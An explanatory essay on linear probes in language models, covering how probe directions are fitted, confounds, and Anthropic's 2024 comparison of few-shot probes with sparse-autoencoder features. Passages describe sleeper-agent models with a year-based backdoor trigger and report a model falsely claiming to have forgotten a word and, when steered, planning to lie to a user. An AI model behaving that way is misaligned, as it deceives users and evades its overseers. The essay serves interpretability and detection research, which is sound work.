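# Can linear probe directions be read from their top-activating examples?

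## Linear probes, directions and the two tests applied to them

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal numbers of a neural network to check whether those numbers carry information about some property of the input. Without changing the network, researchers feed it texts they have labelled yes or no for that property (for example, whether the text is about cooking), record the numbers it computes, and fit a weighted sum of them that separates the two groups. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the method, in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, to studies from around 2015 that tested whether a layer held information about parts of speech, semantic roles or sentence length. Safety researchers now also use probes to look for deception and hidden backdoors.

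A probe has one weight for each number it reads, so its weights can be drawn as an arrow in the same space as those numbers, called the probe direction. Suppose a probe separates cooking from everything else. If its direction is also the network's own "cooking" direction, the texts that score highest on it should be recognisably about cooking, and pushing the network along it should make the output turn to food. A probe can fail both tests and still classify well. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) found that directions built from a handful of examples mostly failed both.

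### Activations and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, a list of numbers that usually runs to thousands of entries in a large model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, a layer doesn't overwrite the vector it receives. It computes an update and adds it:

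new vector = old vector + attention update + MLP update

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network inside each layer) transforms each token's vector separately. The vector at any layer is the initial one plus everything the layers so far have added, a running total called the residual stream. Its value for one token at one layer is an activation, written h from here on.

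Later layers all draw on the same total, so a vector that a researcher adds at layer 10 reaches layer 11 and every layer after it. The stream's individual coordinates also have no special status, because one could rotate the axes and adjust the weights to match while leaving the computation essentially unchanged. There is therefore little reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything by itself. If the stream represents a concept at all, the concept may lie along any direction, as a weighted mix of many coordinates.

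### A probe worked by hand

The labelled data can be ordinary passages that have or lack a property. In a much cruder version, a researcher can write a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", follow it with "yes" in the positive example and "no" in the negative one, and record the activation at the last token of each.

Given an activation h, the probe computes w·h by multiplying each coordinate of h by the matching weight in w and adding up the products. If the result exceeds a threshold, the probe outputs yes. Researchers fit w in several ways, the simplest of which is subtraction.

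Take an invented network whose activations have three numbers. "Whisk two eggs" gives (4, 1, 2) and "The court adjourned" gives (2, 2, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives w = (2, −1, 1). The cooking text then scores 8 − 1 + 2 = 9, the court text scores 4 − 2 + 1 = 3, and halfway between them, at 6, is a natural threshold. Here is how the probe does on four texts that played no part in making it:

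| Text | About cooking? | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmer the onions | yes | (4, 0, 1) | 9 |
| The soufflé fell | yes | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Stir the paint well | no | (4, 2, 1) | 7 |
| The train was late | no | (1, 1, 1) | 2 |

At a threshold of 6, the probe classifies two of the four examples correctly, which is no better than chance. At a threshold of 4, it classifies three correctly. Because accuracy depends on the threshold, researchers often prefer a measure that doesn't use one. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. There are four such pairs here, and the probe ranks all of them correctly except the soufflé and the paint, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

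The paint example suggests that this direction may have more to do with instructions to stir things than with food. Two training texts are too few to tell, even with a respectable AUROC on four more.

### Why anyone expects directions to carry meaning

The expectation goes back to earlier work on word vectors. Researchers noticed that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", which suggested that a single direction separated male words from female ones. This pattern is well known but inconsistent. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, note that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

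The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues credit its present popularity to *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of very small networks. As Barez and colleagues state the hypothesis, multiplying the activation by the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to the activation shifts the model's behaviour towards the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) is referring to this second part when it calls the hypothesis the basis for steering.

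The strong version of this claim, that all or nearly all concepts have directions, looks false because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction captures. The weak version is that only some concepts have directions. Lee and colleagues fairly object that nothing could refute it, because a defender can always reply that the counterexample wasn't one of the "some". They would prefer a claim about one concept, in one model, at one place in that model, on one dataset.

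In 2023, Nanda and colleagues studied a model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained on its activations to distinguish black pieces from white ones did poorly, at 62–75% accuracy. Probes trained on the same activations to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but the researchers hadn't at first thought to use the labels that showed this.

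*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) also argues for linear structure from the transformer's architecture. Parts of a transformer read the residual stream through purely linear maps, notably the last step, which turns the stream into scores for the next token. The paper's theorem is that anything such a map can extract in every context must lie in a subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent) that stays the same across contexts. To test this, Saurez, Lee and Har trained a two-layer transformer on division in modular arithmetic and replaced its linear output step with a nonlinear one. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but in runs where it hadn't arranged the numbers in a circle, a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. This is decent evidence that linear read-outs encourage linear structure. But the theorem assumes that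 a linear map can extract the concept. It doesn't show that any particular concept of interest meets that condition, or that the direction useful for extracting a concept is also the one the network uses to write it.

### More concepts than coordinates

A space with a thousand dimensions has at most a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model plausibly needs far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent the additional concepts by letting directions overlap slightly, which works because any one text involves few of the concepts at once. *Toy Models of Superposition* demonstrated this in small artificial networks. Barez and colleagues stress that it remains a hypothesis for large language models.

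The price is interference: a read-out meant for one concept picks up some of another. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, set this out with two vectors for each concept. The representation vector a is what the network adds to its activations when the concept is present, and the probe vector b is what one multiplies by to read the concept back. If z is the strength of each concept in a text, the reading for concept i is

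score for i = sum over all concepts j of z_j × (b_i · a_j)

A clean reading needs b_i to be perpendicular to the representation vectors of all the other concepts. It doesn't need b_i to equal a_i.

Garg and colleagues illustrate this with the concepts "cat" and "happy"; the numbers here are made up. Suppose the network represents "cat" as (1, 0, 0) and "happy" as (1, 1, 0), which overlap. The probe vector (1, −1, 0) detects "cat" perfectly, because its dot product is 1 with the cat vector and 0 with the happy vector. But steering with this probe, by adding its vector to an activation, adds two units of "cat" and removes one unit of "happy", since (1, −1, 0) is twice the cat vector minus the happy vector.

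Their main theorem shows that linear probes need more coordinates than nonlinear decoders. If a text involves at most k of m concepts, a nonlinear decoder can recover them all from on the order of k·log(m/k) coordinates. Linear probes need at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k), and on the order of k²·log m is enough. The width they require therefore grows roughly with k² rather than k. The number of storable concepts can still be exponential in the number of coordinates, which is encouraging for superposition, but storing a concept linearly doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can read it.

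### The unsupervised alternative

Unlike a probe, which finds only what someone thought to label, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that rebuilds an activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary, with a training penalty that keeps most of the weights at zero. Each dictionary item is a feature, which has a direction and, on any given token, a strength. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals. Because no one chose in advance what the features should represent, people have to work that out after training, and the two tests come from that effort.

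### The reading test and the steering test

In the reading test, a researcher runs a large collection of text through the model, scores every token against the direction and collects the top-activating examples. A person then tries to name what the examples have in common. Templeton and colleagues showed examples from the top 20 texts for each feature, and for one feature nearly every passage mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. A direction passes if the person finds a name that also fits high-scoring texts not used to choose it. It fails if the top texts seem to have nothing in common, or if the obvious name is wrong.

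In the steering test, the researcher changes the model's activations during a run and checks how the output changes. For a probe direction w, the researcher replaces the activation h with h + c·w, where c sets the strength of the change. When Templeton and colleagues forced the bridge feature to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. A direction passes if the output changes in the way one would expect from the direction's name.

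Adding w to any activation raises its probe score by w·w, so a higher score is not evidence of success. In the cooking example, adding w moves "The train was late" from (1, 1, 1) to (3, 0, 2) and raises its score from 2 to 8, well past the threshold. Whether the model then writes anything about food depends on what the later layers do with (3, 0, 2).

Passing one test also doesn't guarantee passing the other. The cat detector above would rank cat texts perfectly and still steer badly. In theoretical work, Park and colleagues found a way to compute angles between concept vectors under which measuring and steering agree. Lee and colleagues point out that this result covers only the final layer, whereas researchers report their best probing and steering results in the middle layers.

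### What accuracy leaves open

Researchers usually judge a probe by its accuracy or AUROC on held-out data (labelled examples not used in fitting), rather than by either test. A high score shows that one can decode the label from the activations. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from the claim that the model uses the information to produce its output. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) grade interpretability results by the strength of the claim each can support, and place a successful probe near the bottom of their scale. On manipulation, *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) warns that a classifier may separate the classes well even though no consistent direction leads from one class to the other.

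One worry is that a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost any labels. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed checking for this by training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and measuring how much worse it does, a check Barez and colleagues recommend. A large gap rules out the explanation that the probe just had enough freedom to fit any labels. It doesn't rule out confounds, which are properties that go along with the label in the data but aren't the intended concept. If every cooking text in the training set is an instruction and every other text is a statement, a probe for instructions will beat the random-label control by a wide margin even if it only detects cooking.

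Detection can work very well under these conditions. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and switch to a harmful policy when it gives 2024. A direction made from the literal "yes" and "no" answers to the question about danger picked out the triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%, although the data used to make it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation was that triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, the high AUROC mostly reflects the gap between the two groups and is weak evidence that this direction represents "I am doing something dangerous".

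For a probe to be transparent, a person who hasn't seen the training labels should be able to name its concept from the top-activating examples. The person shouldn't know the labels because someone who expects the probe to detect danger will find danger in many texts. The name should then predict the probe's scores on new material, including material unlike the training set, where a confound and the real concept don't always occur together. If the claim is also that the model uses the concept, steering along the probe's direction should change the output as the name predicts and leave unrelated behavior mostly unchanged. A monitoring team may reasonably settle for less, because a probe can be useful before anyone understands what triggers it. But if AUROC is the only evidence for a "deception" probe, its name comes from the people who labelled the data.

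## Anthropic's 2024 comparison of probe directions with learned features

The Anthropic paper is mostly about sparse autoencoders, and probes are a side issue. After presenting many features that people could name and steer with, Templeton and colleagues addressed the objection that training a dictionary of millions of features might not be worth it, since other researchers had been finding useful directions with linear probes for years.

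The researchers gave two reasons to use SAEs rather than probes, neither of which needed an experiment. First, an SAE only has to be trained once, after which one or a few well-chosen prompts are usually enough to find a feature for a new concept, whereas each new probe may need its own dataset. Second, an SAE can reveal features that no one thought to label. When the researchers told Claude 3 Sonnet to forget a word and it falsely claimed to have done so, a feature for internal conflict was active just before the reply, which they say they might not have predicted.

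Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors, also ran a small comparison. He made probe directions from the same few prompts the team had used to find its features, to see whether the directions were as easy to read as the features and as effective at steering the model.

### The same examples, used differently

For each concept, the team recorded the middle-layer activation at the last token of one or two positive texts and one or two negative ones, then subtracted the negative average from the positive average to get w, as in the cooking example. This is simpler than training a classifier, which the word "probe" suggests.

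The texts were usually the ones the researchers had used to find the matching feature. If they had found it with positive texts alone, they wrote negative ones afterwards and tried to control for everything except the concept.

The team used positive and negative prompts as a filter to find features. The features most active on a prompt are often about its punctuation, syntax or particular words, so the researchers looked for features that were active on all the positive prompts and, often, inactive on the negative ones. They then judged the remaining features with the help of labels written by a language model. For example, if the positive text is a gushing compliment and the negative text is a lukewarm one, the filter might leave one feature for flattery and another for exclamation marks. A person could then read the two labels and choose flattery. A probe direction w computed by subtraction,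 however, includes both, and the method has no later step for removing the exclamation marks.

Both methods started from the same prompts, but the feature's direction also drew on the SAE's training on a large text collection. The prompts only had to pick that direction out of the dictionary, while the few-shot direction came from the prompts alone. This is a reasonable comparison for someone who already has an SAE and wants a direction quickly, but it's a poor guide to which method would do better if the probe had more data.

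Templeton and colleagues also don't report accuracy or AUROC for the few-shot directions, so the experiment can't show whether any of them classified well but was still unreadable.

### Reading the directions

The team displayed the few-shot directions with the same software it used for its features. For features, the software collects the top-activating examples along with random passages from evenly spaced bands of activation strength. The passages come from two public research datasets, The Pile (excluding "books3") and Common Crawl.

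Templeton and colleagues report in one sentence that, in every case, they were "unable to interpret the probe directions from their activating examples". They describe the cases only as "a few case studies of interest" and don't say how many directions they tried to interpret. The appendix lists seven concepts for the steering experiment, which may or may not be the ones in the case studies.

They didn't publish the passages either. Readers can check a feature's name against the examples on its page in the online version, but there is no equivalent for the probe directions. Without the passages, "unable to interpret" could describe two different outcomes. The top passages might have had nothing in common, or they might have shared something that seemed unrelated to the concept, such as a list format. In the second case, the direction would have been readable, and reading it would have exposed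 a confound, which is arguably the purpose of the test.

The paper mentions no blind raters, so whoever read the passages presumably knew which concept to look for. That matters less for a negative result, because a failure to find flattery in the top passages is more convincing when the reader was looking for it. Mixing in unlabeled random directions would have been more useful than blind raters, because the team could have checked whether the few-shot directions looked any more coherent than noise.

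The choice of text collection is a bigger worry. Neither collection includes the "Human:" and "Assistant:" dialogues on which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude, and Templeton and colleagues warn that the examples may therefore not clearly show what a dialogue-related feature does. The same would apply to a probe direction. If a training text ended with "Assistant:", its last token would be where the model is about to reply, and a direction taken from there might depend on something that rarely occurs in web pages. The paper doesn't give the format of the texts, so this is only a possibility. This was less of a risk for the features, because the SAEs were also trained on ordinary text without such dialogues.

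The reading test was also fairly easy for features to pass. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique posted soon after the paper, points out that the Golden Gate Bridge feature fits its name only when it is very active, which the post estimates by eye at under 10% of the feature's activations. The paper's own scoring gives the median text that activates the feature a zero for relevance to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that features become less specific at weaker activations, but reply in effect that the strongest activations influence the model's behaviour most. The team judged probes by their top examples too, so the probes failed an easy test, and its easiness doesn't explain why they failed.

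### Steering with them

For the steering experiment, the team chose seven concepts for which steering with the feature had already worked and one or two positive and negative texts were enough to find the feature quickly.

In the published examples of steering that worked, setting the gender-bias feature to five times its highest observed value made the model complete "I asked the nurse a question, and" with "she" and remark that nursing had historically been a female profession. With the sycophancy feature at the same multiple, the model effusively praised a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". By default, it had told the user the saying was old. The secrecy feature made the model plan, in its written-out reasoning, to lie to the user. The code-error feature, at three times its maximum, made the model produce an error message for correct code.

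Few-shot directions steered about as well as features for two of the seven concepts, gender bias and agreement. They failed for secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and developing methamphetamine. It's hard to see a pattern, since they worked for agreement but not for the closely related concept of sycophancy.

The two kinds of steering used slightly different arithmetic. To steer with feature i, which has direction d_i, the team "clamped" it: in the SAE's weighted sum, they replaced the feature's strength f_i with a chosen value c. They left everything else alone, including the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The two operations are therefore

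feature steering: h becomes h + (c − f_i)·d_i

few-shot steering: h becomes h + c·w

On a token where the feature is inactive, f_i is zero, and clamping adds a fixed vector just as few-shot steering does. Where the feature is active, the difference is still modest. If c is five times the highest observed value, c − f_i is between four and five times that value for any f_i in the observed range. The formula therefore probably doesn't explain why one method worked and the other failed. However, Templeton and colleagues clamped features at every token position and don't specify where they added the few-shot vectors, so the two methods may have differed in which positions they changed.

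Strength is harder to compare. With one positive and one negative text, adding w once to the negative text's last activation gives exactly the positive text's activation, so a multiple of 1 has a natural meaning. Features typically needed values outside their observed range to produce interesting effects. The team suspects this is because a feature usually occurs together with related ones, whereas clamping changes only one. They mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum, and found that extreme multiples such as 100 typically produced nonsense, like one token repeated indefinitely.

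Lindsey tuned the few-shot vectors by hand, using a procedure similar to a binary search. He lowered the multiple when the output was nonsense and raised it when nothing meaningful had changed, narrowing the range down to steps of 0.1. A failure means that he found no multiple that changed the output meaningfully without making it nonsense. The team acknowledged that the search wasn't systematic but "felt convinced" that it hadn't missed anything interesting. That seems plausible for a direction that does nothing at any strength, but less so for one that works only on certain prompts, and the paper doesn't give the number of prompts he tried.

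Blinding would have mattered more here than in the reading test. Lindsey also led the feature-steering experiments, and the paper doesn't mention anyone scoring the outputs without knowing which method had produced them. It prints no outputs from the few-shot vectors, so readers can't judge how close the five failures came to succeeding. Random vectors of the same length would have been a useful check on the two successes. In the nurse example, the unsteered model already used "she" in three of its five suggested completions. If the few-shot test used that prompt, a fairly small disturbance might have changed the other two to "she", although it would be less likely to produce the remark about the history of nursing by accident.

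### Choosing cases where features had worked

Because the team only considered concepts for which feature steering had succeeded, features had a score of seven out of seven before the comparison began. Half of the table is missing:

| | Few-shot direction steered | Few-shot direction failed |
|---|---|---|
| Feature steered | 2 | 5 |
| Feature failed, or no feature found | excluded | excluded |

Suppose a researcher had chosen 40 concepts in advance, and features had steered 7 of them while few-shot directions had steered 15. If two concepts had been steered by both methods, the top row would contain the same 2 and 5, even though few-shot directions were the better method overall. Nothing suggests that the real numbers look like this, but the experiment couldn't have shown it if they did.

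The excluded row may not be small, because an SAE can fail by having no feature for the concept someone wants. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compared the paper's published lists of safety-relevant features and found rough counterparts in the 34-million-feature SAE for only 7 of 22 features from the 1-million-feature one. A commenter replied that the lists probably weren't exhaustive and bet that at least some of the missing features existed. The tally is therefore weak evidence about how many concepts the larger SAE missed, but it shows why it matters who picks the concepts.

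The selection also has one advantage. For all seven concepts, successful feature steering had shown that some direction in the middle layer could produce the behaviour. When a few-shot direction failed, it was therefore because the subtraction had not found such a direction, rather than because the model had none or the team had chosen an unsuitable layer.

In *EIS XIII*, Stephen Casper (2024) criticized the paper for "cherry-picked proofs of concept". In the discussion below the post, he proposed choosing a set of changes to the model in advance and then using SAEs to make them, which would remove the selection problem. He also objected that the paper had no baseline for edits made with SAEs, which is a little too strong, since the few-shot vectors are a weak baseline. Another commenter on *EIS XIII* allowed for "a brief interlude in the appendix" but wanted benchmarks, such as a test of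 whether clamping sycophancy features changes the model's score on a standard sycophancy test. With such a benchmark, the few-shot vectors could also have been scored numerically instead of judged by eye.

### The few-shot limit

Templeton and colleagues say that their negative results concern the "few-shot" regime, in which one has only a handful of examples, and don't make probes or steering vectors useless in general. They note that people can collect more examples for most applications, and that other methods may then steer as well as features or better. They expect features to be most valuable for uncovering concepts that no one had thought to specify, and they leave a rigorous comparison to future work. Researchers have since disagreed about the results of such comparisons, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

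One or two examples is very few compared with what the steering literature recommends. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) state in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* that steering methods need many contrasting pairs that clearly show the wanted or unwanted behaviour. Sycophancy was one of the five concepts for which the few-shot directions failed. With a single pair, the direction includes every difference between the two texts, even those unrelated to the concept.

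## How labelled examples become a direction, and what else enters it

Subtraction is only one way to turn labelled examples into a direction. Other methods, given the same examples, can produce a very different direction that classifies better, partly because it uses coordinates unrelated to the concept.

### From averages to trained classifiers

Written as a formula, the subtraction in Anthropic's experiment gives the mean difference

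Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the positive average and μ₀ the negative one. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements, Marks and Tegmark call a probe that uses it a mass-mean probe. Δμ depends only on the two averages, so it would be the same whether the positive examples formed a tight cluster or scattered so widely that many of them lay among the negative ones.

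Logistic regression, which is what people usually mean by training a linear probe, does take the scatter into account. It converts the score into a probability of "yes",

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where b sets the threshold, and it changes w and b step by step to bring the probabilities closer to the labels. If the weights start at zero, every example begins with p = 0.5. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, the first step of plain gradient descent then moves w exactly along the mean difference. From then on, each example affects w in proportion to its remaining error. Examples that the probe already classifies confidently hardly count any more, so the final direction depends mostly on difficult ones near the boundary. Researchers usually add a penalty for large weights, and a strong enough penalty keeps w close to the mean difference.

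*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also uses a linear support vector machine, which fits the boundary with the widest gap between the two classes.

The Fisher discriminant takes account of scatter with a formula instead of step-by-step training:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. Its diagonal entries give the variance of each coordinate among examples of the same class, and the other entries describe how pairs of coordinates vary together. Multiplying by the inverse, Σ⁻¹, shrinks directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot and enlarges those in which they vary little. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that if both classes are Gaussian (bell-shaped) with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC. With enough data from such classes, logistic regression gives the same direction.

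### Weight on a coordinate where the classes do not differ

A made-up network with two coordinates shows the effect. The average negative example is at (0, 0) and the average positive one is at (1, 0), so Δμ = (1, 0). Within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.9, so the rows of Σ are (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1). The direction Σ⁻¹Δμ is then proportional to (1, −0.9).

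The best classifier therefore gives the second coordinate almost as much weight as the first, although both classes have the same average on it. The second coordinate is useful because it measures most of the noise in the first. If an example's second coordinate is 2, its first coordinate is probably about 1.8 too high, and subtracting 0.9 × 2 corrects for that.

The correction leaves the gap between the average scores at 1 but reduces the variance of the scores within each class from 1 to

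1 + 0.81 − 2 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19

The gap grows from 1 to about 2.3 standard deviations. If the classes are Gaussian, the AUROC rises from 0.76 for the mean difference to 0.95.

With real activations, one often can't compute Σ⁻¹ at all. Σ has one row for each of several thousand coordinates, and if there are fewer examples than coordinates, it has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to every diagonal entry:

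w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This formula describes a whole family of directions, with the Fisher discriminant at one end (when the inverse exists) and the mean difference at the other. In the two-coordinate example, its members are proportional to (1, −0.9/(1 + λ)). The last column below gives the cosine of the angle with Δμ, which is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

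| λ | Direction | AUROC | Cosine with Δμ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −0.90) | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| 1 | (1, −0.45) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 9 | (1, −0.09) | 0.78 | 0.996 |
| very large | (1, 0) | 0.76 | 1 |

Sadeghi and Becker computed this family in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, using answers labelled true or false and restaurant-style reviews labelled positive or negative. They expressed λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per coordinate, because the raw scale differs so much between models, with τ about 0.01 in the LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. Classification was best near λ = τ, with a held-out AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference.

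The directions that classified well were also far from the mean difference, with cosines of only 0.25–0.46, or angles of roughly 63 to 76 degrees. In the invented example, the angle for the best classifier was 42 degrees. Someone who reads "the truth direction" in a paper therefore needs to know how the researchers fitted it. Sadeghi and Becker also measured steering along the family and found that it worked best nearer the mean difference.

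A very small λ can give a misleading direction when examples are scarce. As λ approaches zero, the direction approaches the part of Δμ that is orthogonal to every difference between training examples of the same class. It then depends on whatever happened not to vary within the classes, which may be a quirk of a small dataset. With one positive and one negative example, there are no within-class differences, so Σ is zero and every member of the family points along the mean difference. This adjustment therefore couldn't have improved the few-shot directions that Anthropic made from a single pair.

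### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists had the same problem when interpreting the weights of classifiers trained on brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two sensors. One records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the other only the heartbeat. The best weights are (1, −1), because subtracting the second sensor from the first leaves just the brain signal. A surgeon who read those weights as a map of the brain would wrongly conclude that both sensors had picked up the signal, and might operate in the wrong place.

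Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a filter, and the direction in which the signal appears in the data a pattern. Some of a filter's weights cancel interference, as in the earlier "cat" detector, while others amplify the signal, and one can't tell which a single weight does from its sign or size. In another of their examples, the best classifier gives twice as much weight to a sensor with no information about the class as to the informative one. These weights are right for classification, since they raise the correlation between score and label from 0.83 to 0.92.

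A pattern has a more direct interpretation, because its entries show how strongly, and with which sign, the signal appears in each coordinate. The paper's main theorem gives a way to recover it. For a single filter w, the pattern is proportional to

a = Σₕw

where Σₕ is the covariance of all the activations, with both classes together. Each entry of a is the covariance between one coordinate and the filter's score, so it measures how far that coordinate tends to rise when the score does.

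Applying this to (1, −0.9) recovers the direction of the mean difference. The within-class part of the covariance gives (1 − 0.81, 0.9 − 0.9) = (0.19, 0), and the part due to the gap between the classes adds another multiple of (1, 0). Sadeghi and Becker show that the Fisher discriminant's pattern is always proportional to Δμ. Mean-difference probes therefore use the pattern as their weights, whereas most trained probes use a filter.

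Filter and pattern point the same way if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Haufe and colleagues say that the coordinates are hardly ever uncorrelated in brain data, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to be in a residual stream, where the model writes many overlapping concepts into the same coordinates. How misleading a filter is depends on the data. Simulations based on electrode recordings suggest that large weights on signal-free channels are unlikely in most cases.

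Researchers still convert a classifier's weights, or filter, into a pattern before interpreting them. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity*, for instance, does this for classifiers trained on connections between brain regions. The conversion doesn't repair a bad probe, however. Haufe and colleagues warn that the pattern is only as correct as the filter it came from. If a probe has learned to detect exclamation marks instead of the intended concept, the conversion will produce a clean pattern for exclamation marks.

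### Testing patterns in image models

Nobody knows the true direction of a concept in a language model, so it is hard to check whether the filter or the pattern comes closer to it. This is easier in image models, because researchers can add an object to a picture without changing anything else. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) used such edits to compare the two kinds of concept activation vector, the usual name for a probe direction in image research.

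They put timestamps on some photographs of skin lesions, brightened some X-rays of hands, and generated cartoon birds whose species depended on a single body part. For each picture, they subtracted the activation without the concept from the activation with it and treated the result as the true direction. They then compared it with two directions computed from labelled examples. One was the weight vector of a support vector machine, and the other was a pattern, which for yes/no labels is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes.

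In VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, the pattern had a higher cosine with the true direction at every layer and on all three datasets, but the support vector machine separated the examples better. Pahde and colleagues therefore recommend filters for deciding whether a concept is present, and patterns when the direction itself matters. The cosine comparison somewhat favours the pattern, because the "true direction" is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. But they also checked which neurons had the largest weights for the timestamp concept. The pattern's top neurons responded to timestamps, while the filter's included unrelated ones.

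Another test measured whether the classifier's output depended on the concept. Each bird species had one defining part, and the other parts were random, so the classifier had to use the defining part. The test detected the full dependence in VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, another image classifier, when it used patterns, but understated it when it used filters. A poor direction can therefore make a model look less dependent on a concept than it is, although every method gave a perfect score in a third classifier, ResNet18.

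Trained weights were also sensitive to choices unrelated to the concept, including penalty strength, random seed and units of measurement. In unpenalised logistic regression, multiplying a coordinate by 1,000 divides its weight by 1,000, which leaves the score unchanged. The same change multiplies the coordinate's mean difference by 1,000. Rescaling the coordinates before training helped the filters, but the patterns still aligned better.

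These results come from image classifiers, but the problem can also occur in language models. Sadeghi and Becker found that the mean difference in Gemma contained a large component that was useful for neither classification nor steering.

### How many examples a direction needs

A mean difference calculated from a sample is the true difference plus noise, because the average activation of a small set of texts differs from the average of its whole class. Each coordinate contributes only a little noise, but a language model's activations have thousands of coordinates, so the noise can add up.

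For illustration, take a network with 4,096 coordinates, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ, and let the true class averages lie 10σ apart. With n unrelated examples in each class, every coordinate of the estimated difference has a noise variance of 2σ²/n. Over all the coordinates, the squared length of the noise is about 8,192σ²/n, while the squared length of the true difference is 100σ². Since the noise is nearly perpendicular to the true difference, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about

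10 / √(100 + 8,192/n)

| Examples per class | Cosine with the true difference | AUROC on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

With one example per class, about 99% of the direction's squared length is noise. It still classifies reasonably well because the classes are so far apart that a ninth of the gap between them is enough. At ten examples per class, the AUROC is almost perfect, although the direction is still about 70 degrees from the true one. The AUROC therefore levels off long before the direction stops improving, and a researcher who stops collecting examples at that point may end up with a direction that is mostly noise.

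Matched pairs help a great deal because texts that differ only in the concept share most of their accidental features, which cancel in the subtraction. If the noise in the two texts has a correlation of 0.9, the variance of their difference is a tenth of what it would be for unrelated texts, and a single pair gives a cosine of 0.33, as good as ten unrelated examples per class. Anthropic's team tried to control for everything except the concept when it wrote negative texts, so a cosine of 0.11 is probably too low an estimate for those directions.

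The 10σ gap is arbitrary, and real noise isn't independent across dimensions. The expected squared length of the noise depends only on the total variance, so correlations don't change it, but they do concentrate the noise in the directions along which texts vary most. In a real model, the error in a direction estimated from a few examples might therefore resemble a recognisable feature, such as a topic or a format, rather than random noise.

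### Confounds in yes/no data

Collecting more examples reduces the noise but doesn't remove a confound. If the positive texts are longer than the negative ones on average, a thousand of them will give a precise estimate of the concept plus length. If a confound in the previous illustration shifts the positive class by 5σ, perpendicular to the concept, the cosine between the estimated direction and the concept's direction can't exceed 10/√125, or about 0.89, even with unlimited data. If the confound's shift is as large as the concept's, the limit is about 0.71.

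In the earlier question about danger, the answer word is a confound, because the direction includes the difference between "yes" and "no". One can balance the answers by adding the question "Are you doing something safe?" and counting "no" as its positive answer. Both classes then contain each question once and each answer once. If the model only added a vector for the question to a vector for the answer, the mean difference would be zero, so any remaining difference must come from how the model combines the two.

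Tone can be a confound in the same way, as with the gushing and lukewarm compliments. Topic can be one too, for example if the examples of deception come mostly from crime stories and the honest ones from encyclopedias. Using pairs with the same topic, length and tone reduces the problem, but only for the differences someone thought to control.

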